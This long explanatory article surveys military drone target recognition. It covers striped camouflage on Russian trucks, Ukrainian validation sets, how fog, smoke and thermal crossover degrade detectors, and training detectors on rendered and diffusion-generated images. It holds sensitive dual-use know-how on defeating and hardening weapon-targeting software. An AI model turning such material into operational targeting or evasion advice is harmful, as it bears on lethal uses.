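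Even if the stripes work at first, developers can add photographs of striped trucks to the training set. The stripes may then make a truck easier to identify, because little else on the battlefield has them. The detector's reliability depends on how many trucks are striped. Suppose one object in 500 is a Russian truck, and a stripe detector finds every striped truck but also flags one in 10,000 other objects. About half of the objects it flags will be striped trucks if 5% of the trucks are striped, rising to about 91% if half of them are. The paint therefore protects trucks best while it is rare, which is also when developers have few photographs of it.

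Russia can respond by changing the pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology platform, said Russian forces are constantly testing new camouflage. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be for software to cope with an endless supply of new patterns. Moore had already warned that programmers could spend huge amounts of time dealing with such tricks for little gain.

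Crews could also paint stripes on wrecks and sheds. A drone whose recogniser had learned stripes as a shortcut for "truck" might then attack those too.

### The Avengers team's test set

Avengers, a Ukrainian team, has built a test for some of these changes. The team began as a volunteer group in 2022 and became part of the Defence Ministry's work on Delta, the country's battlefield information system. According to CSIS, the team first trained models on roadside camera video to follow advancing Russian vehicles. Those models became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads, so the team had to switch to drone video with different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

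The team now checks its models on a validation set of images that shares no content with the training data. If a model is meant to detect a particular Russian tank, the set includes that tank in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. Developers can then compare the model's results on plain and altered tanks of the same type. A random split of the training images does not reliably allow this comparison. If most of those images show plain tanks, a model can fail on every netted one and still get a high average score.

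CSIS says that the set also gives an accurate picture of false positives. That requires images of harvesters, sheds and the inflatable decoys that both armies use, as well as images of hidden tanks. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a research collection that labels metal and plastic tanks as separate classes. Similar labels would let Avengers measure how often a model mistakes a dummy for a real tank.

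CSIS gives no scores from the validation set. In its summary, it says that AI software counters decoys and camouflage, but in the same report it calls them one of the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition. Scores for each kind of alteration would show which description is more accurate. CSIS also does not mention wrecks among the test images. A new kind of cage or shell can enter the set only after someone has photographed it.

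## How do weather, dust, smoke and heat degrade recognition?

Bad weather can make even an unaltered vehicle unrecognisable, partly by removing detail from the image and partly by making it look unlike the training data.

### Haze and fog in visible light

Particles in the air absorb some of the light from a target and scatter some of it aside. They also scatter daylight into the lens, which puts a pale veil over the picture. Koschmieder's law, the standard model of fog in images, combines the two effects. If J is the brightness of a point in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and t the share of light that gets through, the camera records

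I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−sR)

R is the distance, and s is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the air removes light. The veil adds the same brightness to a target and to the ground beside it, so the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. For a target seen against the horizon sky, contrast therefore falls as

C(R) = C0 × exp(−sR)

where C0 is the contrast in clear air. Against darker ground it falls faster, because the veil also brightens the ground.

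Weather reports give visibility, V, instead of s. The US Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986), a handbook for weapon designers, takes V as the distance at which 2% of visible light gets through. That makes s about 3.9/V. With 2 km visibility, s is 1.96 per kilometre, and a target 1.5 km away keeps exp(−2.93), or about 5%, of its contrast. If it stood out by 40 of the camera's 256 grey levels in clear air, it now stands out by two. (Some researchers use a 5% cut-off, which makes s about 3/V. The same target would then keep 11%.)

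Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the noise. With only two grey levels, the outline may survive, but most of the shading that distinguishes a hatch from the plate around it is gone. Moving closer helps a lot because contrast falls exponentially with distance. At 1 km, the target would keep 14% of its contrast.

### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera measures an apparent temperature because it receives both the radiation that surfaces emit and the radiation they reflect from the sky, the sun and nearby objects. Bare, shiny metal emits weakly and reflects strongly, and under a clear sky it can look much colder than it is. A film of water emits strongly, so rain can change a vehicle's apparent temperature even before it cools the metal.

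Recognition depends on the difference between the target and its background. If the air transmits a share τ of the radiation per kilometre, a real difference ΔT appears as roughly ΔT × τ^R after R kilometres. Suppose a parked tank is 4 degrees warmer than the grass around it. With illustrative values for τ, the camera would measure:

| Conditions | Real difference | Transmitted per km | Apparent difference at 1.5 km | At 4 km |
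|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light haze | 4° | 85% | 3.1° | 2.1° |
| Humid haze | 4° | 60% | 1.9° | 0.5° |
| Thick fog | 4° | 5% | 0.04° | None |
| Clear air at thermal crossover | 0° | 90% | None | None |

Thermal crossover is the time when target and background look equally warm. The U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Weather Effects* explains that most metal targets heat up and cool down faster than soil and vegetation. An idle tank therefore tends to be warmer than its surroundings in sunshine and colder at night. Crossover occurs in between, usually in the early morning and late afternoon.

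The manual gives the duration as a few seconds in bright sunshine and several minutes on cloudy days. The duration also depends on the task. If a task requires a difference of at least d degrees, and the difference changes by r degrees per minute, the target is lost for 2d/r minutes. A camera that can just detect a difference of 0.05 degrees loses the tank for six seconds if the difference changes by 1 degree per minute, and for five minutes if it changes by 0.02 degrees per minute. A recogniser that requires a full degree to make out the turret would lose it for two minutes at the faster rate and 100 minutes at the slower one.

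Thin side skirts also warm up faster than a thick turret, so parts of one tank can blend into the background of a thermal image at different times. After thermal crossover, the contrast reverses and the vehicle appears dark against bright ground. A cold tank at night is therefore close to a photographic negative of the tanks in a recogniser's training data if it was trained only on daytime images.

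Wind brings target and background closer to the temperature of the air, and therefore closer to each other. Cloud, rain and snow also reduce the difference. A running engine is an exception. According to the U.S. Army manual, rain and snow may increase the contrast of an operating vehicle, because they cool its surroundings but barely cool the engine compartment and exhaust. The vehicle may then appear as a hot spot with little of the hull visible around it, which is easy to detect but hard to identify. By contrast, a wreck in the sun can have a warm hull and no hot engine.

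Turbulence above hot ground bends light on its way to the sensor and can make a target seem to move or disappear. According to the manual, observers have also seen similar refraction over snow at −25 °F (−32 °C). A sensor looking down from well above the surface is less likely to have this problem.

### Fog, dust and smoke at different wavelengths

Particle size mostly determines whether thermal infrared penetrates smoke, fog and dust, an often-cited advantage that *A High-Performance Thermal Infrared Object Detection Framework with Centralized Regulation* (2025) also lists. A particle scatters radiation best when its radius is close to the wavelength, and scattering falls steeply when the radius is much smaller than the wavelength.

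Visible light has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. Thermal cameras use the mid-wave band, at 3 to 5 micrometres, or the long-wave band, at 8 to 12. Most haze particles are smaller than a micrometre, so they dim visible light far more than thermal radiation. Fog droplets are often large enough to block both. The table follows the Department of Defense handbook, whose radar figures are for millimetre waves:

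| | Visible | Mid-wave and long-wave infrared | Millimetre-wave radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | Large loss | Small loss | Almost none |
| Humid air without haze | Small loss | Significant loss | Some loss |
| Fog | Large loss | Often large, depending on droplet size | Some loss |
| Falling snow | Large loss | Similar to visible | Some loss |
| Dust from vehicles and shells | Large loss | Similar to visible | Brief loss from large debris |
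| Smokes in use in 1986 | Large loss | Smaller loss | Negligible |

Visibility is a poor guide to how well a thermal camera will work. Two fogs with the same visibility can block different amounts of thermal radiation because their droplets differ, and a humid day can look clear while water vapour absorbs much of the radiation. Changing the wavelength generally helps little in dust, because dust contains particles of so many sizes. The dust plume behind a moving column hides the vehicles but reveals the column's position.

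Humidity also thickens some smokes, because their particles absorb water from the air. The handbook gives a yield factor, which is the mass of smoke produced per unit of material released. For hexachloroethane smoke, this factor rises from 1.5 at 10% relative humidity to 5.5 at 90%, so the same grenade can produce nearly four times as much smoke on a damp day.

The 1986 ranking no longer holds for every smoke. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* says that newer obscurants can degrade thermal imagers, some radars and lasers. Graphite flakes, for example, block thermal radiation. Smokes that burn hot can also hide a target behind their own heat and may appear as false targets.

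Mid-wave and long-wave infrared images are not interchangeable as training data. Hotter objects emit more of their radiation at shorter wavelengths, where reflected sunlight also matters more. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), the mid-wave band suits aircraft exhaust plumes, while the skin of a fast aircraft shows up in the long-wave band. An exhaust that dominates a truck's mid-wave image may be much less prominent in a long-wave one.

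### What weather changes in a radar image

SAR usually works at centimetre wavelengths, which pass through haze, smoke and most fog with little loss. Thermal crossover does not affect SAR either, but weather still changes the ground that the radar records.

Water makes soil reflect radar more strongly. Smooth soil with a relative permittivity (its electrical response compared with empty space) of 3, typical of dry ground, reflects about 7% of a radar wave arriving straight on. At a permittivity of 20, typical of wet ground, it reflects about 40%, an increase of 7.5 decibels. A side-looking radar receives scattered waves rather than this direct reflection, so the change in a real image will differ, but several decibels is plausible. Steel reflects nearly all of the wave whether wet or dry, so rain makes a vehicle less bright relative to the ground. Networks trained on MSTAR can rely on this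 contrast, so rain alone could lower their accuracy.

Leaves and twigs scatter centimetre radar waves, so a summer canopy can hide a tank that would be visible among bare trees in winter. Dry snow is fairly transparent to these waves, but wet snow absorbs them. A radar recogniser can therefore work through a storm but do worse the next morning because the ground has changed.

### From a poor image to a wrong answer

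The early layers of a neural network respond largely to edges, where neighbouring pixels differ in brightness. Fog reduces those differences, which weakens the signals passed to later layers. If the detector's confidence score then falls below its reporting threshold, the operator sees no box around the target.

Even when enough contrast remains for a detector to draw a box around a vehicle, the image may have too little detail to label it correctly. Identifying the exact vehicle model takes the most detail, so that ability is usually lost first. A closed-set recogniser must still assign one of its known labels to the blurred shape. Snow and rain also add streaks and specks to the image, and wet mud or settled snow replaces the texture of the vehicle's paint.

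According to the handbook, battlefield fires add clutter and false targets to thermal images. Sun-warmed rocks or patches of bare soil can do the same. In *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes*, Peck used an infrared intrusion alarm with two detectors to measure how the thermal radiation of grass and snow changed over days and seasons. Such an alarm responds when the radiation reaching its detectors changes at different rates, so ground that warms unevenly can trigger it with no intruder present. A neural network uses shape as well as warmth, so it should be less prone to such false alarms, but small or distant targets show little shape.

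The camera's own processing can also reduce the contrast between a target and its background. Automatic gain control spreads the temperatures in view over the available grey levels. In the simplest version, if a scene spans 20 degrees, a 4-degree difference between a tank and its background gets about 51 of 256 levels. If a fire widens the span to 200 degrees, the same difference gets five levels, even though the tank and the air haven't changed.

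### Crossover in real thermal images

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measured several of these effects on real long-wave images. The targets were small drones, not ground vehicles, and the detectors only had to find them. For the main test, the researchers trained a YOLOv8 detector on 120 video sequences from the CST Anti-UAV dataset and tested it on 60 others. The dataset's annotators had marked the frames in which a drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings.

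The detector missed 37.7% of drones in frames without thermal crossover and 65.3% in frames with it. More than half of the drones in the collection were marked as in crossover, so for these targets it was common, not a brief event at dawn and dusk. Some of the difference may be because drones in crossover were also smaller or in front of more complicated backgrounds.

Background mattered at least as much. The detector missed 11.9% of drones over water and 22.2% against the sky, but 64.3% in front of buildings and 67.8% in urban areas. Buildings also produced the most false alarms, at 11.1% of all detections, partly because the detector mistook aircraft for drones. Buildings made up 43% of the training frames, so a shortage of such images does not explain the result.

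The researchers also saw the detector lose drones abruptly when automatic gain control changed the contrast. In another test, they used footage of the same flights from two thermal cameras with different viewpoints. A detector trained on the sharper camera's footage scored 61.4 on the other camera's, almost as high as a detector trained on that other camera's footage (62.5). A detector trained on the less sharp footage scored 45.9 on the sharper footage, compared with 69.0 for a detector trained on the sharper footage. (These scores are like mAP50 but require only 25% overlap.) Replacing an army's thermal cameras could therefore reduce detection accuracy even in good weather.

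### Weather painted onto clear images

When real weather changes, traffic, light and background change too, so researchers often add artificial weather to clear images. This keeps everything else the same, including the labels.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten strengths of artificial fog to visible-light video of drones. They trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The table gives the stricter score, which is averaged across overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of the clear-trained detector's loss that fog training recovered.

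| Fog strength | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 | Not applicable |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 | 63% |
| 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 | 73% |
| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 | 67% |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 13% |

In moderate fog, at least two-thirds of the loss in performance came from the detector's unfamiliarity with foggy images rather than from missing detail, because a detector trained on fog could still find the drones. The thickest fog probably hid most of the detail. The public figures for Maven in snow can't be split this way because they don't include a model trained on snow and tested on the same images.

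Most of the failures were missed drones. At a fog strength of 0.07, the detector trained on clear images found 38.2% of drones, down from 91.9%. When it did find a drone, the box it drew fitted about as well as before. Training on fog lowered performance on clear images by 5.2 points, mainly through extra false alarms.

The score falls fastest somewhat after the onset of fog, not at the onset as Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude. Their first step takes fog strength from 0 to 0.05, while each later step adds only 0.01. The score falls by about 4 points per 0.01 over the first step and by about 9 points in each of the next two. Their method also ignores real distances and puts the thickest fog in the middle of the picture, where the camera operators had kept the drones. With uniform fog of the same average strength, the detector trained on clear images scored 49.2 in the lightest fog and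 11.4 in the thickest.

Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, used a game engine to render the same drone flights in clear and bad weather. Averaged over several YOLO detectors, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of detections that were false barely changed. Falling leaves instead added false alarms, with little effect on overall accuracy.

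*WiSE-OD* (2025) applied artificial corruptions to a standard collection of infrared images. One detector scored 65.5 on clean images, 56.4 with fog, 22.0 with frost and 9.8 with snow. This ranking may reflect how the effects were simulated more than how real weather degrades thermal images. If the software draws snowflakes as bright specks, as it would on a photograph, they will look hot in a thermal image, although real flakes are cold. The fog score is just as doubtful, because real fog's effect on a thermal camera depends on the size of its droplets.

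None of these experiments tested recognition through battlefield dust or military smoke. Safdar and colleagues blame confidentiality for the lack of large labelled infrared datasets of military objects, which leaves current detectors poorly tested on those objects.

### Do gains on painted weather carry over to real weather?

Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that conclusions from synthetic tests depend on how faithfully the simulation represents reality. The most direct check uses street scenes with ground vehicles. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added fog to 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo's driverless-car collection. They estimated the distance to every point in an image and applied Koschmieder's law, so distant cars faded more than near ones. They then trained detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. These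 are the mean average precision scores of one detector type, out of 100:

| Training images | Clear test images | Painted fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Painted fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Painted fog, 50 to 300 m | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Training with synthetic fog clearly helped detection in synthetic fog but not in real fog. For vehicles alone, synthetic fog lowered the score of a detector trained only on clear images from 42.6 to 33.0, and training with fog brought the score back to 40.9. On 1,140 photographs of real fog, the detector trained only on clear images did slightly better than the other two. A second method of adding synthetic fog gave no advantage on the real photographs either.

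Real fog is only one reason for the low scores in the last column. The photographs also came from different cameras and a different part of the world, and those changes may have hidden a small benefit from fog training. A fairer test would use real images taken by the same camera on the same roads, in clear weather and in fog.

Making simulated fog look more realistic may not improve recognition. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, and the participants judged fog from a new simulation method more realistic than fog from an older one in 93% of comparisons. But detectors trained first on the new fog and then on real fog did no better than detectors that started with the old fog.

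Painted fog was somewhat more useful as preparation for training on real fog. A detector trained on the real photographs without any painted fog scored 25.5 on a held-out part of them. Training first on painted Waymo fog lowered the score to between 24.5 and 24.9 at the usual learning rate (how far each training step changes the model). At ten times that rate, the scores were 25.7 and 26.1, and the older painted collection reached 26.7. The 25.5 baseline used the usual rate, so the higher rate may account for some of this small gain.

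Lenhard and colleagues report more encouraging results on real images. Adding their rendered weather to the training data raised mAP50 by an average of 12.7 points on one public collection of drone photographs. But that collection contains summer and winter scenes without visible rain, snow or fog, so the gain doesn't show that the detectors would work better in such weather. The larger training set may also account for some of the gain. When the researchers compared rendered weather with the same number of ordinary synthetic images, using a detector designed for drones in front of trees, the weather images gave no consistent benefit on the public collections.

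They also filmed drones in summer and winter from two fixed camera positions. Before any training on rendered weather, the detector missed 31.3% of drones in summer and 20.8% in winter at the first position, and 7.6% and 2.5% at the second. Bare trees may have given the drones less to blend into. But at the second position, mAP50 fell from 90.9 in summer to 74.9 in winter, and false detections rose from 1.0% to 5.4%. Training on rendered weather cut those winter false detections to 0.6% but lowered mAP50 further, to 67.5, mainly because the boxes around small drones fitted less well.

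Labels for real weather are scarce and sometimes unclear. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* describes the CST collection as including fog, while Levy Birkental and colleagues say it contains no bad weather. In the street-scene experiment, training on roughly 800 photographs of real fog brought the score to 25.5, while 270,000 images with artificial fog had left it near 6. Much of that improvement probably came from adapting to the new cameras and roads as well as to the fog. A drone unit's closest equivalent would be a few hundred labelled images from its own cameras, taken in bad weather over the ground where it flies.

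## Can simulated photographs and thermal images replace real ones?

A drone unit can photograph its own sector in bad weather, but it usually cannot photograph enemy vehicles that have not arrived there yet, so developers can simulate those images. In public tests, adding simulated photographs reduces the number of real ones a detector needs, but detectors trained only on simulated images are poor at telling similar vehicles apart.

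### Why real images are scarce

An army must pay for crews, equipment and range time even to photograph its own vehicles, and the images show only that week's weather. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, list these costs along with restricted access to military data. For enemy vehicles, developers often depend on press photographs, parades and captured examples. Better images may exist in classified archives that most developers cannot use.

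A trained person also has to label each image, because others can't reliably tell modern tanks apart. Thermal images are even harder to label because small targets show little detail in them.

Even a large set of real images may not represent the next mission, because the appearance of targets changes with technology and military doctrine (Heslinga, 2024).

### Three ways to make an image

**Rendering** starts with a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle. TNO, the Dutch institute behind the camouflage tests, places such models in panoramic photographs of real places and takes virtual pictures from many distances and directions. Because the software places the vehicle, it can automatically record the vehicle's label and the exact box around it. But the method needs an accurate model, and TNO got its models from the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

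**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, the model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description. General-purpose models can draw a convincing armoured car but often get the details of a particular type wrong, so developers adapt them with a few real photographs. A common method, LoRA, leaves each of the model's large weight matrices W unchanged and learns a small correction:

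W′ = W + BA

If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it holds 9 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 3,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 3,000, so training adjusts only 192,000 numbers. This makes it practical to adapt the model separately for each vehicle type.

**Editing** starts from a real photograph. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe software that inserts a new object into a scene, changes an existing one, or converts the whole picture, for example from day to night. TNO used this kind of editing to add camouflage to vehicles in photographs. Editing can keep the real background and camera noise, but it is hard to turn a photograph of a tank's front into an accurate view of its engine deck.

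### Rendering and diffusion on the same test

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues compared rendering and diffusion at TNO. They used 959 web photographs of 15 vehicle types, including several similar tanks, howitzers and troop carriers. They tested on 449 of them and trained on either 8 or 24 photographs per type.

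To make the diffusion images, the researchers adapted a model called FLUX to each vehicle type, using the same 8 or 24 photographs. One language model described the photographs, another wrote new descriptions in the same style, and FLUX generated 150 images per type. A general-purpose detector then drew a box around the vehicle in each image.

FLUX often drew vehicles from the front even when instructed to use another viewpoint. In a second version, Fokkinga and colleagues therefore gave it an edge map, a line drawing that software had extracted from a rendered vehicle. The edge map set the vehicle's outline and direction, and FLUX filled in the paint, light and surroundings.

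They trained a detector called RF-DETR on each combination of images. The table gives its mAP50, averaged over three runs.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only (no real photographs) | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Diffusion only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Edge-guided diffusion only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real + diffusion | 70.9 | 85.9 |
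| Real + edge-guided diffusion | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real + rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real + rendered + diffusion | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real + rendered + edge-guided diffusion | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Training on 2,250 rendered images alone gave a much lower score than training on 120 real photographs. The rendered images were much more useful as a supplement, adding 14.9 points to the score with the smaller set of photographs and 4.8 with the larger one. With 8 photographs per type, adding 4,500 artificial images, both rendered and edge-guided, brought the score to 82.7. That was almost the same as using 24 photographs per type, or 240 more in total, without any artificial images.

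The results in the "diffusion only" rows still depend on real photographs, because FLUX learned each vehicle's appearance from them. Training the detector directly on those photographs worked better than training it on FLUX's pictures. FLUX probably lost some vehicle detail but added useful variety in lighting and surroundings, which would explain why the two sources worked best together. In a study of construction safety, Mahmoudi and Mancas also found that neither simulated nor generated images alone transferred best to real images.

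Edge maps helped when photographs were scarce. But with 24 photographs per type, their effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.3, which is within the variation between runs. Edge maps also require three-dimensional models, and one of the main advantages of diffusion is that it can work without them.

The comparison is somewhat generous to all the detectors. Fokkinga and colleagues used another 150 real photographs, ten per type, to choose the best version of each detector during training. A developer who had only eight photographs of a vehicle would not have these extra photographs and might choose a worse version.

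The test photographs limit the conclusions more seriously. As in TNO's camouflage test, they are mostly close-ups, so they are a poor test of recognising a tank that is 20 pixels long, half hidden behind a wall or missing its turret. They may also favour ordinary diffusion over edge guidance, because FLUX tends to generate the same frontal close-ups that are common in web photographs. The ranking could change for photographs taken by a drone from 100 metres above.

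### Does variety matter more than realism?

Domain randomisation means varying simulated images as widely as possible. Developers change the light, background, paint, distance and pose, sometimes well beyond what looks natural, so that real images fall within the range the detector has learned to handle. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, several studies found that increasing variety often helped more than increasing visual realism.

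Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, tested variety on the same 15 vehicle types. They made two sets of 12,000 rendered images. One used 100 backgrounds, several paint schemes, and vehicles facing every direction at 10 to 100 metres. The other used four backgrounds, one paint scheme, four directions and three distances. These are the mAP50 scores of one of their two detectors:

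| Real photographs per type | No rendered images | Rendered, little variety | Rendered, much variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 28.1 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 54.1 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| 24 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 |

Variety added 13 points with no real photographs and 16 points with two per type, but only about 2 points with 24 per type. Both sets were the same size, so the gains did not come from having more images. But all the settings changed together, so the table does not show which mattered most.

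How much simulation helps also depends on how similar the vehicles are. *The effect of simulation variety* (Eker, Heslinga and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with four quite distinct vehicles, in which a detector trained only on varied renderings scored 95 on real photographs. Simulated images alone may therefore be enough for an army that only needs to tell a truck from a tank, but probably not for one that needs to identify the exact model.

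A drone-detection study from the German Aerospace Center supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. In *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2025) first trained on about 10,000 synthetic images designed to resemble their test sites. When they switched to about 131,000 much more varied synthetic images plus 5,200 real ones, the share of missed drones at one site fell from 37.2% to 19.7%. The larger number of images, their greater variety and the inclusion of real ones could each have contributed.

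Some kinds of realism do matter. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) noticed that detectors trained on renderings were better at recognising vehicles whose computer models had more polygons, the small flat faces that make up the surface. Their model of the Russian T-90 tank had 12,261 polygons, while their model of the American M109 howitzer had 625. They then simplified the detailed models, which gradually turned the T-90's smoke-grenade launchers, for example, into a plain block. With the models reduced to about 1,000 polygons, mAP50 fell by 3 to 8 points, depending on the method and detector.

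This fits the evidence for variety. A detector can work despite unnatural lighting in the renderings because lighting does not distinguish a T-90 from a Leopard, but it works less well when the renderings omit the vehicle parts that do. Developers with limited time should probably improve their crudest vehicle models and vary the backgrounds before trying to make each picture look like a photograph.

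### Why do a few real photographs help so much?

Heslinga's detector scored 41.1 after training on 12,000 rendered images. Adding 30 photographs, two of each type, raised its score to 70.1. Hofmeijer and colleagues call the reason for the improvement an open question and list several possible explanations.

The detector may be using rendering artefacts as shortcuts. Suppose only the T-90 is rendered with crisp small parts. A detector could learn that such parts mean "T-90" and then apply that label to many real tanks, because all real tanks have them. A few real photographs of other tanks would show that the rule is wrong.

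The polygon experiment offers some support for this. Detectors trained on the original models chose the T-90 and several other types far too often, and most of those types had detailed models. When Eker and colleagues simplified only the detailed models, accuracy rose for some vehicles whose crude models had not changed. This is consistent with the detector having used the amount of detail as a cue. Eker and colleagues caution that texture quality and model accuracy may matter more than polygon count.

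Another explanation is that simulated images differ from real ones in noise, blur or fine texture. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a method called PASTA, whose developers found that fine detail varied less in synthetic images than in real ones. Randomly changing that detail during training significantly improved detection in real images, so the mismatch causes some of the loss in performance. Adapting to one camera is unlikely to explain the TNO result, though, because web photographs come from many cameras.

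The third explanation concerns the network's later layers, which combine edges and textures into parts and whole objects. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a comparison in which detectors trained on real and synthetic images differed mainly in those layers. If the early layers are already adequate, a few real photographs might be enough to correct the later layers. This wouldn't explain what the later layers had got wrong, though they could have learned a rendering artefact, for instance.

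Real photographs may also supply details that the computer models lack. To separate these explanations, researchers could add real photographs of 14 vehicle types and check whether recognition of the fifteenth improves. It should improve if the detector mainly needs to learn what real photographs look like, but much less if it needs details of that particular vehicle.

Adding real photographs of some vehicles could even make a detector worse at recognizing a vehicle it has seen only in renderings. This matters because an army may have many photographs of its own vehicles and only renderings of a new enemy one. The detector could then learn that any image that looks like a real photograph shows one of the types with real photographs in the training set. Viewing angle caused errors in Shaya's radar networks in much the same way. Both TNO studies used the same number of photographs for every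 type, so they do not test for this.

### Simulating heat

A rendered colour photograph needs the vehicle's shape, surface and lighting. A thermal image also needs the temperature of every visible surface. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes simulations that calculate it from sunlight, the surrounding air and heat flowing through the object. For a flat plate, a simple heat balance is

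ρcd × (rate of warming) = absorbed sunlight + heat from inside − heat lost to the air − net heat radiated away

where ρ is the material's density, c its specific heat and d its thickness. If 300 watts per square metre remain after the losses, a steel plate 10 millimetres thick warms by about half a degree per minute at first. A plate 50 millimetres thick warms only a fifth as fast. A computer model made for colour pictures normally records neither the thickness of the armour nor the position of the hot engine behind it.

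The software must then turn temperature into radiation. *VisionSIM* (2026), which presents a simulator for robot sensors, describes the signal from each point as the sum of emitted and reflected radiation:

signal = ε × U(T) + (1 − ε) × L

Here ε is the surface's emissivity, from 0 to 1, U(T) is the camera's response to a perfect emitter at temperature T, and L is the thermal radiation arriving from the surroundings. Bare metal has a low ε, so it can look colder than it is.

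The air between target and camera absorbs some of the infrared radiation and adds its own. The camera blurs the image, its pixels respond unevenly, and its electronics round the signal to a limited number of levels. *A System for the Generation of Synthetic Wide Area Aerial Surveillance Imagery* (2018) lists these among the effects a realistic infrared simulation needs. Automatic gain control then changes the contrast again, often by a method the manufacturer keeps secret.

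Translating colour photographs into thermal images avoids these calculations but requires guessing how hot each surface is. A parked tank can look the same in a colour photograph whether its engine stopped five minutes ago or last week, but the two thermal images would differ greatly.

### A test with thermal drone images

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler approach that imitates the look of a thermal image without calculating any temperatures. They used FLUX to generate 1,362 backgrounds that looked like thermal images, placed computer models of drones in front of them and made the drones glow with random strength. They produced 20,000 images and added blur and noise to some.

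They trained nine detectors on these images, on 100 real thermal images, or on the simulated images followed by the real ones. They tested them on 3,000 other real images. The largest RF-DETR model scored as follows:

| Training images | mAP50 | Stricter score (50% to 95% overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated | 88.0 | 46.3 |
| 100 real | 97.2 | 69.8 |
| 20,000 simulated, then 100 real | 97.6 | 71.3 |

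The detector trained only on simulated images still found most drones, but the boxes it drew around them fitted poorly. Training on simulated images before real ones improved the stricter score of all nine detectors. Eight gained between 1.5 and 6.3 points. The ninth, an older design called Faster R-CNN, rose from 1.2 to 36.4 because it had learned almost nothing from 100 real images alone.

Liiv and colleagues trained each detector only once, so a gain of 1.5 points could be chance, although it is more convincing that all nine detectors improved. For most of the detectors, they also used the 3,000 test images to choose the best version during training, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

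The simulated drones were too uniform. Real drones heat unevenly, and they scored more than four times as high on a common measure of how sharply brightness changes within the target. The simulated backgrounds, however, were over three times as varied as the real ones by one measure, because real thermal backgrounds often fade to a nearly even grey. In this case, varying the simulated images did not make up for the physics the simulation left out.

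Real thermal images also differed from one another. The real images available for training differed from the real test images in overall brightness by about 60% as much as the simulated images did. Liiv and colleagues link such differences to the cameras and their automatic gain control.

Adding 19,875 colour photographs of birds to the simulated set raised the stricter score for all nine detectors. Liiv and colleagues suggest that the photographs helped the detectors tell drones from similar shapes. But mAP50 fell for all four RF-DETR models, so the photographs seem to have helped those models fit boxes more closely around drones rather than find more of them.

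This experiment does not show how well a full heat simulation would work, and it involved finding drones rather than identifying vehicles. Telling two tanks apart in a thermal image would probably require more accurate heat patterns, because the differences that distinguish them are smaller.

### Vehicles nobody has thought to simulate

Developers can only simulate what they know about or can imagine. Before turtle tanks appeared, a developer could have rendered thousands of T-72s and never put a metal shed over the turret. Domain randomisation does not remove this limit, because someone has to choose what to vary. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to close the gap between simulated and real images completely.

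Simulation can still shorten the delay after a new modification appears. Once a few photographs of a metal shell exist, a modeller can build a rough copy, guessing at the sides the photographs don't show, and render it on several tanks, from many angles and in different light.

Simulation is also useful for testing known weaknesses. A tester can render the same tank, in the same place and light, with and without a cage. If the detector recognises the bare tank in 80% of views and the caged one in 50%, the cage caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Real footage rarely allows such a controlled comparison. The tester can then vary the cage's height or the spacing of its bars to find where recognition starts to fail.

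As with painted weather, such a result is only as good as the simulation. In 2024, Fokkinga and colleagues studied this problem in ordinary road traffic, using virtual copies of driving videos from Karlsruhe and their own virtual copy of a junction in Eindhoven, which they simulated by day and night and in dry and wet weather. They found that simulated tests could approximate a detector's real performance, but that without real images for comparison, it was hard to tell whether a simulation was accurate enough.

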